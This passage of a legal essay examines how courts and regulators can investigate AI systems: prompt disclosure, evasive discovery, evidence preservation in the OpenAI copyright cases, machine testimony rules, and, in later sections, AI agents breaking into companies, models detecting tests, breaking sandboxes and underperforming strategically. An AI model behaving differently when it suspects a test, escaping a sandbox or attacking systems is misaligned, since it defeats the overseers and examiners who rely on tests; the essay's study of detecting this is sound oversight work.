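
Richlin was more protective in the Midjourney case. In June 2026 he let the studios withhold prompts they had tried but not used in their complaints. He reasoned that these were very few compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts in dispute, so withholding them would not distort the damages. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that this makes it harder to learn how much effort it takes to produce an infringing image, which many people consider relevant to fair use.

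The protection may do little in practice, though. Richlin noted that nothing stopped Midjourney from looking up the studios' prompts in its own records. Any developer can do the same when someone tests a model on its servers, unless the order restricts logging, as the EU's regulation can.

Testifying experts can expect less privacy than lawyers. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a climate case, the historian Naomi Oreskes used an AI tool to pick out potentially relevant documents for an expert report. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure of the prompts in May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the district court put the order on hold while it considered an objection. Oreskes used the prompts to sort documents, not to test a model. An expert whose opinion rests on a model's answers would probably have an even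 weaker case for withholding the questions.

The simplest approach for a court-ordered examination would be to separate exploring from testing. The requesting party's consultants could first try whatever they liked in private. The testifying expert would then give the neutral person a fixed list of prompts, run all of them, and disclose the whole log. If the party wanted to use a result from the private phase, it would have to disclose how many attempts it took to get it. These disclosures would also guard against chance findings. An expert who tests 20 job categories for bias at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about one to look biased by chance even if none is, and a judge who sees only that one would be misled.

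### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how an examination can proceed when no court has set the terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credit for its models.

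As under Rule 35, the agreement set the scope in advance, with seven questions and a range of dates, but here the company under examination helped write it. OpenAI chose the dates, which ended before its agents had finished breaking into OpenAI's own systems. It also added a question about whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behavior. The scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident fit a broader pattern.

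About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it left the investigators with transcripts of what the agents had done and no way to test what they would have done under other instructions. A judge could have ordered OpenAI to keep the model and run an agreed set of prompts on it in isolation.

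The choice of transcripts was also a problem. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To check this set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but because most of the transcripts were missing small parts, the set captured only a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. The check was good and took little effort, although even matching all 100 messages would not rule out a gap of about 3 percent.

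Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had made up about 5 percent of the attackers. The reviewing agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. An order could require a second reading by an unrelated model. That model would need to have public weights and run on OpenAI's premises, to avoid sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

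The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps. It raised their rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off filters that had been blocking their analysis. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. But the investigators could not insist on any of this help, and they knew that a harsh report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in. They wrote that this concern had affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. A court-appointed examiner can disregard whether a report will discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

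## When the company's answers are evasive or its records are gone

An examiner with a court order still depends on the developer for much of the evidence, and a developer can answer every question without revealing much. Rule 37(a)(4) treats an evasive or incomplete answer as no answer, so a company can't satisfy a request with a page of vague sentences. The other side can file a motion to compel, and the company normally pays for the motion if it loses. But most of the heavier penalties apply only after a company has disobeyed an order, so it risks little by answering evasively at first, and it may welcome the delay.

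### Ways of not answering

Companies commonly evade requests with blanket objections. Their lawyers call every request vague, overbroad and unduly burdensome, then promise some documents "subject to" those objections, so the requesting party cannot tell whether anything is missing. Since 2015, Rule 34 has required the company to give specific grounds for each objection and say whether it is withholding anything because of it. In *Fischer v. Forrest* (2017), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck complained that many New York lawyers were ignoring the change and warned that those who continued to do so would lose all their objections except privilege.

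A company can also read a question so narrowly that "no" is literally true. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had no existing tool that could search for their "intellectual property". They say it had already searched its records of business customers' outputs for the examples of copying in the *Times*'s complaint. Both statements could be accurate, since no software recognizes intellectual property as such. The committee that drafts the rules wrote in 1993 that parties should not read requests in an "artificially restrictive or hypertechnical manner", and that those who do risk sanctions. The newspapers could also have made a narrow reading harder by asking whether OpenAI had ever searched any of its outputs for any publisher's text, and if so when, with what software and in which records.

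A company can also evade a request by producing so much material that nobody can find the important part. Rule 34 requires a party to produce documents either as it normally keeps them or labeled to match the requests. The first option does little to help the requesting party when the documents are data files whose names mean nothing to an outsider. According to the newspapers' motion, OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the 78 million conversations it had fought to withhold had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. An order for an AI examination should require an index of what each dataset contains and what the company used it for.

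Heavy redaction can make a production just as useless. According to the motion, the first version of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. OpenAI had applied them with an AI tool it had modified for the purpose. Judge Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing, and OpenAI delivered a less redacted version a week before fact discovery ended.

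Rule 26(g) is meant to discourage all of this by making a lawyer sign every response and objection. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the response follows the rules, is not meant to cause delay and is not unreasonable. If a lawyer breaks this rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both, even if nobody has disobeyed an order. A reasonable inquiry by an AI developer's lawyer should include asking the engineers who built the relevant tools.

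*Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, a patent case, shows the strength and the limits of these duties. Near the end of the trial, a Qualcomm witness revealed that she had relevant emails the company had never produced. Qualcomm later found more than 46,000 such documents, and in 2008 a magistrate judge ordered it to pay Broadcom about $8.5 million. She also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers, but lifted those sanctions in 2010 after finding that they had not acted in bad faith. A lawyer who relied on a client's wrong answer may therefore escape sanctions. That is a gap when only the client's engineers know what its systems can do.

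### The witness who didn't know

A company that has to answer questions in person could otherwise send someone who knows very little, so Rule 30(b)(6) requires it to prepare its representative to testify about information "known or reasonably available" to the company. The witness does not need personal knowledge, but the company has to gather what it can from documents, current and former employees, and other sources.

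OpenAI chose an employee, John Vincent Monaco, to testify on its behalf on three topics about regurgitation (a model's reproduction of its training text) and Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on the problem. He testified on January 27, 2026. On April 7, Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) explained why she had found his preparation inadequate.

Monaco estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing for all three topics. He had looked at source code, meeting notes, part of a colleague's testimony and a few other documents, but had spoken to nobody except lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times. He could name only three colleagues outside the legal team who had worked on Giraffe, and said that to name others he would have to check the meeting notes, which he had just reviewed. When asked whether the four of them had done most of the work, he paused for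 18 seconds and said he couldn't say.

OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times, often with a single word such as "form" or "scope". Wang found that Monaco became more evasive as the objections continued, and that together they had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination.

Wang's remedy was mild. The plaintiffs wanted six more hours with Monaco, and OpenAI had already agreed to three and a half. Wang left open the possibility of another two and a half hours at OpenAI's expense if that wasn't enough, and told the two sides to discuss what further evidence OpenAI should produce. She put off deciding on sanctions until OpenAI's testimony was complete, but warned that they could include money or a recommendation to treat certain answers as OpenAI's admissions. Courts in New York sanction a company for its representative's failings only when those failings are egregious, and they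 don't count extra deposition time as a sanction.

The order also distinguishes honest ignorance from poor preparation. If a properly prepared witness still does not know, then the company does not know, and the court can hold it to that answer. The company could then have trouble introducing the missing fact at trial. If the witness was poorly prepared, the answer shows only that nobody looked, and the company has to try again.

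This distinction is useful for AI because developers don't know many things about their systems. When Monaco was asked who knew how many times OpenAI had run a certain procedure, he doubted that any single person did. That may well have been true, but several people could have worked it out together, so the information was reasonably available to the company. But finding out why a model gave a particular answer might take months of research, and the research might fail. A court is unlikely to require that much preparation, though it could still require the witness to know which tests the company has run, what the results were and what it has never tested.

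### The duty to keep evidence

A better-prepared witness is no help if the records are gone. A party must start preserving relevant evidence once it knows about a lawsuit or should expect one. In practice, it suspends routine deletion and tells staff to keep what they have, which lawyers call a litigation hold.

Rule 37(e) governs electronic records that a party should have kept but lost because it did not take reasonable steps. It applies only if nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm, such as extra discovery or a bar on related evidence. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can presume that the lost records were unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party. A federal appeals court confirmed in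 *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that the judge or jury needs only to find this intent more likely than not.

Before 2015, negligence was enough for an adverse inference in New York's federal courts. Laura Zubulake, the saleswoman who sued UBS, got one in 2004 after the judge found that bank employees had deliberately deleted emails. She would probably have a good case for one under the current rule too. A plaintiff whose opponent was merely careless can now get only the milder measures, even if the lost records were the best evidence in the case.

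#### The order to keep deleted chats

This problem arose on a huge scale with OpenAI's chat logs, because the company normally deletes a conversation within about 30 days of a user asking it to. The *Times* sued in December 2023 and asked OpenAI the next month to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on.

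OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it was already keeping, and that preserving them was disproportionate. Wang refused on May 16. She described a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence.

Her example points to a statistical problem that a larger sample can't fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users delete 10 percent of ordinary conversations but 60 percent of those that copy articles. If 100 conversations in every million originally contained copied articles, only about 44 in every million of the remaining conversations would. An examiner who sampled a billion of the remaining conversations would estimate that lower rate very precisely, but it would still be less than half the original rate.

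The order burdened people who had no part in the case, because OpenAI had to keep chats they wished to delete. Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation* (2025) reports that the company argued this set a "dangerous precedent", but that a Manhattan federal judge refused on June 26 to overturn the order.

In her May order, Wang had already invited the parties to propose a narrower approach, including a way to check whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. This seems like the best answer to both concerns. OpenAI could keep a random sample of the chats marked for deletion, compare how often they and the other chats contained the newspapers' text, and delete the sample if there was no meaningful difference. The court ordered a sampling exercise, but the results are blacked out in the public version of the newspapers' later motion.

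The broad obligation ended in October 2025, when Wang approved an agreement between the parties. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion practices for most chats created after September 26, but had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the newspapers had identified. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* treats the orders as a sign of growing tension between data privacy and transparency about AI systems.

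### The newspapers' sanctions motion

The newspapers say OpenAI never fully obeyed the preservation order. Their motion of July 9, 2026, makes three main accusations, none of which the court had ruled on.

First, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI lied about what it could search. In September 2024, its lawyers told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, Monaco said under oath that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. His second deposition took place in April 2026, about six weeks after fact discovery ended. The newspapers say it showed that OpenAI had built such tools for Project Giraffe before they sued.

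Second, they accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say that after December 2023 it deleted billions of consumer conversations and nearly all the logs from its interface for software developers, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also say it kept deleting after the May 2025 order. According to the motion, Wang described at a February 2026 hearing an unresolved issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

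In their third accusation, the newspapers say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They describe this as 10 percent of the sample, although the two figures add up to nearer 9 percent. They also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online.

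They ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" use and copying of their articles. If the court agrees, OpenAI could not dispute that finding, and the jury would hear about both the finding and the deletions. They also want OpenAI to pay their costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Robin Feldman, a professor, who calls a sanctions filing an unusual step.

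OpenAI responded in August by accusing the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in heavily litigated cases.

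OpenAI had made more specific arguments earlier in the year. According to the motion itself, the company told the court that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, and that Giraffe's tests concerned a different question from the newspapers'. The first point may be correct, since a tool that works on 78 million prepared conversations might not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. But that does not explain why OpenAI failed to mention the smaller search, which would have been a good starting point for a compromise.

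The duty to preserve evidence applies to both sides. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* also accuses the *Times* of destroying evidence by secretly deleting records of its own extensive use of OpenAI's models.

No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026. Wang had told the parties to propose a briefing schedule by July 17, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The timing matters because the fair use question is moving ahead separately, with the last briefs due November 6, according to the same site's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). If Wang barred OpenAI from using the sample, OpenAI could no longer rely on its expert's count of 24 verbatim copies in the fair use dispute.

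That bar is probably the newspapers' most reasonable request. If OpenAI's deletions distorted the sample, it should not benefit from how little copying the sample contains. The newspapers want to keep using the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works. The finding they request, of substantial and systematic copying, is harder to justify. The deletions could have hidden a lot of copying that was not systematic, and much of the testimony that might settle the question is redacted in the public motion.

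A separate dispute concerns datasets of books from LibGen, a pirate library, that OpenAI deleted in 2022, before anyone sued. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The deletion breached the duty to preserve evidence only if OpenAI should already have expected a lawsuit. In that case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* notes that the penalties could range from money to a default judgment.

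### Retired models

Replacing a model can cause the same difficulty as deleting logs. Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant in March, its developer updates it in June, and the applicant finds a lawyer in September. If the developer had no reason to expect a lawsuit in June, it had no duty to keep the March version.

The first step is to find out whether the old version still exists. When a model is retired, customers usually can no longer use it, but the developer may still have the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping the same model running for customers could cost millions, so a preservation order should require storage and leave the question of running the model until someone needs to test it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights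 of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Weights alone may not be enough to reproduce what the applicant faced. The developer also needs to keep the rest of the setup, including supporting software and any database the model consulted. These parts change more often than the weights, and some may belong to the customer, so a lawyer who expects a dispute should write to both companies quickly and list each item to be preserved.

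If the old version is lost, the developer may offer its successor for testing. A judge should not accept it without evidence that the two behave alike on the point in dispute, because the developer may have fixed the problem the plaintiff complains about. If both versions have answered some of the same questions, the parties can compare those answers. Otherwise, the judge could let the plaintiff rely on old logs and stop the developer from using the new model's good results as evidence about the old one. Because both measures serve to make up for the loss, the plaintiff would not have to prove that the developer meant to destroy anything.

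### From extra time to default

Judges usually start with the mildest remedy likely to work. In New York's federal courts they consider how deliberate the failure was, whether a lesser sanction would be enough, how long the failure lasted and whether the company had been warned. A company that complies late may still be sanctioned. A federal appeals court wrote in 1979 that giving much weight to "hopelessly belated compliance" would encourage delay.

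| Remedy | What usually justifies it in court | A regulator's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| More time or another witness | The first session was incomplete or someone obstructed it | A second request or interview |
| Payment of costs | The company lost a motion or disobeyed an order without substantial justification | A fine |
| A bar on using certain evidence | The company disobeyed an order, failed to disclose the evidence or lost related records | Refusing to give the company's own tests any weight |
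| Facts taken as established | The company disobeyed an order, and the facts relate to what it withheld | A finding based on the other available evidence |
| Adverse inference | For lost electronic records, intent to deprive the other side of them | An adverse inference, where the law allows one |
| Default judgment | Willful or bad-faith failure that lesser sanctions would not cure | Keeping the product off the market |

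The Supreme Court has upheld some of the harshest sanctions for failing to comply with discovery. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), foreign insurers repeatedly failed to produce records that would have shown whether they did enough business in Pennsylvania for a court there to hear the case. The Court allowed the trial judge to treat it as established that they did. In *National Hockey League v. Metropolitan Hockey Club* (1976), the Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit because the plaintiffs had left important questions largely unanswered for 17 months. It reasoned that severe sanctions also deter other litigants.

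A regulator can fairly easily use the milder remedies, such as asking again, interviewing someone else or, in the EU, fining a provider for supplying misleading information. Whether it can presume a fact against a company depends on the law it enforces. American trade law offers a clear precedent for such presumptions. When a foreign producer does not cooperate to the best of its ability in an investigation of unfairly low prices, the Commerce Department can fill the gaps with evidence unfavorable to that producer. The FTC's rules for its in-house trials also allow adverse inferences and facts taken as established, but those trials begin only after the agency has accused a company of wrongdoing.

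The EU's AI Office would have more difficulty, because the presumption of defect in the Product Liability Directive helps people suing for compensation, not a regulator imposing a fine. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but couldn't force it to admit breaking the law. A rule that treated silence as proof of a violation would raise a similar objection. The office could more easily defend giving no weight to safety tests whose underlying records the developer refused to produce.

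Presumptions are also less useful to a regulator than to a plaintiff. If a court presumes that a hiring tool discriminated, the applicant can win compensation without anyone learning how the tool worked. A regulator that presumes a model can help design a weapon still does not know which safeguard failed or whether other models have the same weakness. It will probably need another examination to find out, though it can keep the model off the market in the meantime.

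## When the AI system's own answers cannot be trusted

Penalties can push a company to answer honestly, but they have no such effect on a model. A model also does not answer under oath, and it may give different answers to the same question. Asking it to explain an answer may not help, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One set of internal calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

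An examiner can still use a model's outputs, but needs to be clear about what they are evidence of. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article, the output is itself the copying, so it is evidence even if the chatbot's statements are unreliable. A chatbot's statement that the article was not in its training data is useful only if the model is a reliable source on its own training, which it usually isn't. Similarly, a hiring tool's answer to whether it discriminates is almost worthless, but its scores for 2,000 pairs of applications could be very good evidence.

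### Can anyone confront a program?

American courts have mostly treated machine output as physical evidence. In a 2015 immigration case, the government used a Google Earth map with a digital tack to show that it had arrested a man north of the Mexican border. A federal appeals court said the tack would have been "classic hearsay" (an out-of-court statement offered as true) if a person had placed it, but was not hearsay because a program had placed it.

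Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) argued that a jury can judge a knife by looking at it, but has to decide whether to believe a machine's report. The report may be false because someone designed the machine to mislead, or because the machine learned to mislead to reach a goal. It may also be ambiguous or rest on a mistake in the analysis. Roth did not think that questioning the programmer always solves this problem, since someone who writes software for a blood test has never seen the defendant's blood.

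She proposed letting the other side test the machine rather than excluding its output. This would include trying different inputs before trial, obtaining the machine's earlier outputs, and showing the jury that its answers are inconsistent. For some machines, she would also require testimony from the people who designed or operated them, or other evidence that supports the result.

In a New York murder case, TrueAllele, the DNA program whose code Martell Chubbs and Corey Pickett had also sought, linked John Wakefield to the guitar amplifier cord used to strangle the victim. It calculated that the DNA on the cord was 5.88 billion times more probable if he had contributed to it than if an unrelated Black person had. Wakefield tried to go further, arguing that the source code was his real accuser and that the Constitution therefore entitled him to confront it. The trial judge asked how anyone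 would cross-examine a computer program. The defense replied that its experts would read the code and that it would then question Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, based on what they found.

New York's highest court ruled against Wakefield. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, meaning that it served as an accusation for use at trial. But she wrote that source code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined", and that Wakefield had been able to question both Perlin and the laboratory analyst. She also faulted him for never filing a motion that showed a particular need for the code.

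Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but she thought the trial judge should not have admitted the TrueAllele results without outside access to the code. She also noted Perlin's testimony that his team had "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2022), she suggested that a protective order could give the defense access in a future case. Welton's Stanford Law Review note (2024) also rejects the idea that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical.

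*Wakefield* is a poor precedent for large AI models. DiFiore could treat Perlin as an adequate substitute for the program because, in her words, he "fully understood" its parameters and methodology. No engineer at a frontier developer understands a large model that well. An earlier ruling in the same case, quoted in the New York Appellate Digest (2019), left open whether an "artificial intelligence-type system" could count as the source of a statement. Only criminal defendants have the right to confront witnesses, though, so someone suing a developer has to rely on discovery either way.

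### The stalled federal rule

Evidence Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on an AI system to show that the method is reliable, but there is a gap for witnesses who are not experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit, testimony that no current rule squarely prevents.

Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. In response, the American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while the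 ACLU and others thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Many considered the term "machine-generated" too broad.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers only AI. Anyone offering AI output would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof of reliability could be enough. The committee would have to publish the revised draft for a new round of comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

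The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs a rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is going ahead with its own rules on AI evidence. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that their text was due in November.

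Jeffrey Bellin, in an article summarized on the Legal Theory Blog, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness could then repeat what a chatbot said only if an exception applied. Roth had thought hearsay law a poor fit for machines because hearsay law relies so heavily on the oath and cross-examination.

The delay matters less for a court-ordered examination, because an expert would normally present the results and Rule 702 would apply. Judges could still consider the factors in the draft's explanatory note, including what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access. A party that wants to rely on its own AI system would thus have a reason to give them that access.

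The note also suggests that validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for a system that nobody can explain. This works only if the system behaves the same way in the studies as in ordinary use.

### Three ways to get a misleading answer

Some misleading answers are ordinary errors, which occur when the model has learned a false pattern, lacks a fact or happens to produce a bad answer on that attempt. These errors do not depend on who is asking, so they should be about as common in a fair test as in use, and an examiner can measure them by asking enough questions. Misleading answers can also arise because the developer presents a different system to the examiner, or because the model detects a test and behaves differently. These two causes are harder to deal with because they make the test unrepresentative.

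#### A different system for the examiner

Roth uses Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example of machines that humans designed to mislead. Their software recognized official emissions tests, partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and relaxed them on the road.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two were Volkswagens, which met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on laboratory rollers. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

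The road tests showed that the laboratory results were misleading but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for an update that did not fix the problem. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. An AI examiner who finds a similar gap between a system's behavior in tests and in use will probably also need documents, testimony and some leverage to explain it.

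A developer can present a different system from the one it releases without intending to cheat. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the version on the site was an experimental one tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd. An examiner might similarly receive a system with stricter filters or different instructions because an engineer thought that version was safer to provide.

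#### A model that detects a test

A model can also change its behavior when it is being tested, without any help from its developer. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented company names or a convenient chance to misbehave.

The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's conduct comes from experiments that change that awareness. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's models, such as withholding information from users. They found causal evidence that the models did this less when they were aware of being tested and more when they were unaware. Those models are now old, but newer ones seem to consider very often whether they are being tested.

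The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

This makes good behavior in those tests less reassuring, but it does not show that the model would behave worse elsewhere. The model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it, or suspect a test and still act as it always does. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. To use invented numbers, if it did so in 90 percent of real conversations, it would have little basis for treating tests differently. If it did so in 2 percent, it could distinguish tests from real conversations quite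 well.

Comparing the model's conduct in the cases where it did and did not consider whether it was being tested may provide little evidence, because the second group can be too small. At a rate of 96 percent, a set of 500 cases would leave only 20 in that group. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misconduct in such cases could be as high as 14 percent. It might also have recognized some of the 20 as tests without leaving any sign of it.

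Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 are similarly hard to interpret. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop could be a real improvement, or the new model could be better at recognizing the test. It voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. But another Claude model, Opus 5.5, had a similar rate of 3.3 percent, so greater suspicion is probably not the whole explanation.

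There is less evidence that models deliberately fail capability tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that the institute had not yet seen them try this unprompted, though that finding is a year old. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

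All this applies to fairly capable models. A simple program that turns a job application into a score cannot detect when someone is testing it, so an examiner would mainly need to worry about errors and about what the developer had supplied.

### What an examiner can check

#### Compare the answers with the logs

The closest equivalent to a road test is to rerun real prompts from the output logs under test conditions and compare the results. Suppose a model refused 70 percent of 400 logged requests for help with a cyberattack but refuses 95 percent of the same requests in the test. With samples this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points, so something else must differ, whether the model version, the filters, the earlier conversation or the model's response to being tested. Real prompts also contain fewer clues that they are part of a test than invented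 scenarios do.

This check is not possible before a model has been used, which is when a regulator might most want to examine it. The developer also supplies the logs, so the examiner needs a way to verify how the developer selected them. Rerunning a prompt may not recreate the original conditions if the model had access to a user's files or earlier chats.

#### Confirm the version

Matching hashes before and after an examination show that nobody changed the weights during it, but not that customers were using the same weights. To establish that customers were using them, a neutral person would have to take the hash from the servers that handle customers' requests. The examined system would also need the same filters and instructions as the one customers used.

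An examiner can also compare behavior by sending the same prompts many times to the test system and to an ordinary customer account. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the weights Meta released. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected the alterations they tried 77 percent of the time. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since companies often compress models to save money. The test could also miss a change that affects only rare prompts, such as requests about weapons.

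#### Test repeatedly and without notice

Repeating prompts can reveal random variation in the answers and changes to the system, but a developer that knows the testing schedule can still prepare for the tests. Testing without notice makes that harder.

American law already accepts undercover testing in housing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a realty company told a Black woman testing for discrimination that it had no apartments available, but told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she had never intended to rent an apartment. An examiner of an AI system could similarly open ordinary accounts under names the developer does not know.

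Discovery is less suited to surprise inspections, because a Rule 34 request has to specify a reasonable time, place and manner. A judge could get around this by letting the examiner test the public product at any time within, say, a two-month period, and by suspending any terms of service that forbid this testing. The developer could raise its objections before the period begins, which should reduce the constitutional problem with such inspections. But some products are available only to approved businesses, and a developer may notice an account that sends thousands of similar prompts.

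Keeping an examination secret also works better against the developer than against the model. If the prompt looks like a test, the model may recognize it as one even though nobody at the company knows about the examination.

#### Look inside the model

An examiner with white-box access can look for internal activity linked to recognizing a test and then suppress it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is the most direct of the four checks because it changes the model's apparent awareness of being tested without changing the scenario.

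However, suppressing one internal pattern can disturb others, so the altered model may not behave as the original would if it were unaware of the test. The examiner also has to find the right pattern. The experiments with lie detectors showed that a tool trained on known examples can fail on new ones, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the model had not noticed the test.

### Who bears the consequences?

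If a developer secretly supplies a different system, a court can treat that like any other deception. It is harder to decide what should happen when a model misleads an examiner and its developer neither intended this nor knew about it.

Roth accepts that programmers may be legally responsible for harmful output even though they are not its only source. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. If companies could avoid liability this way, nobody would compensate the people their systems harmed.

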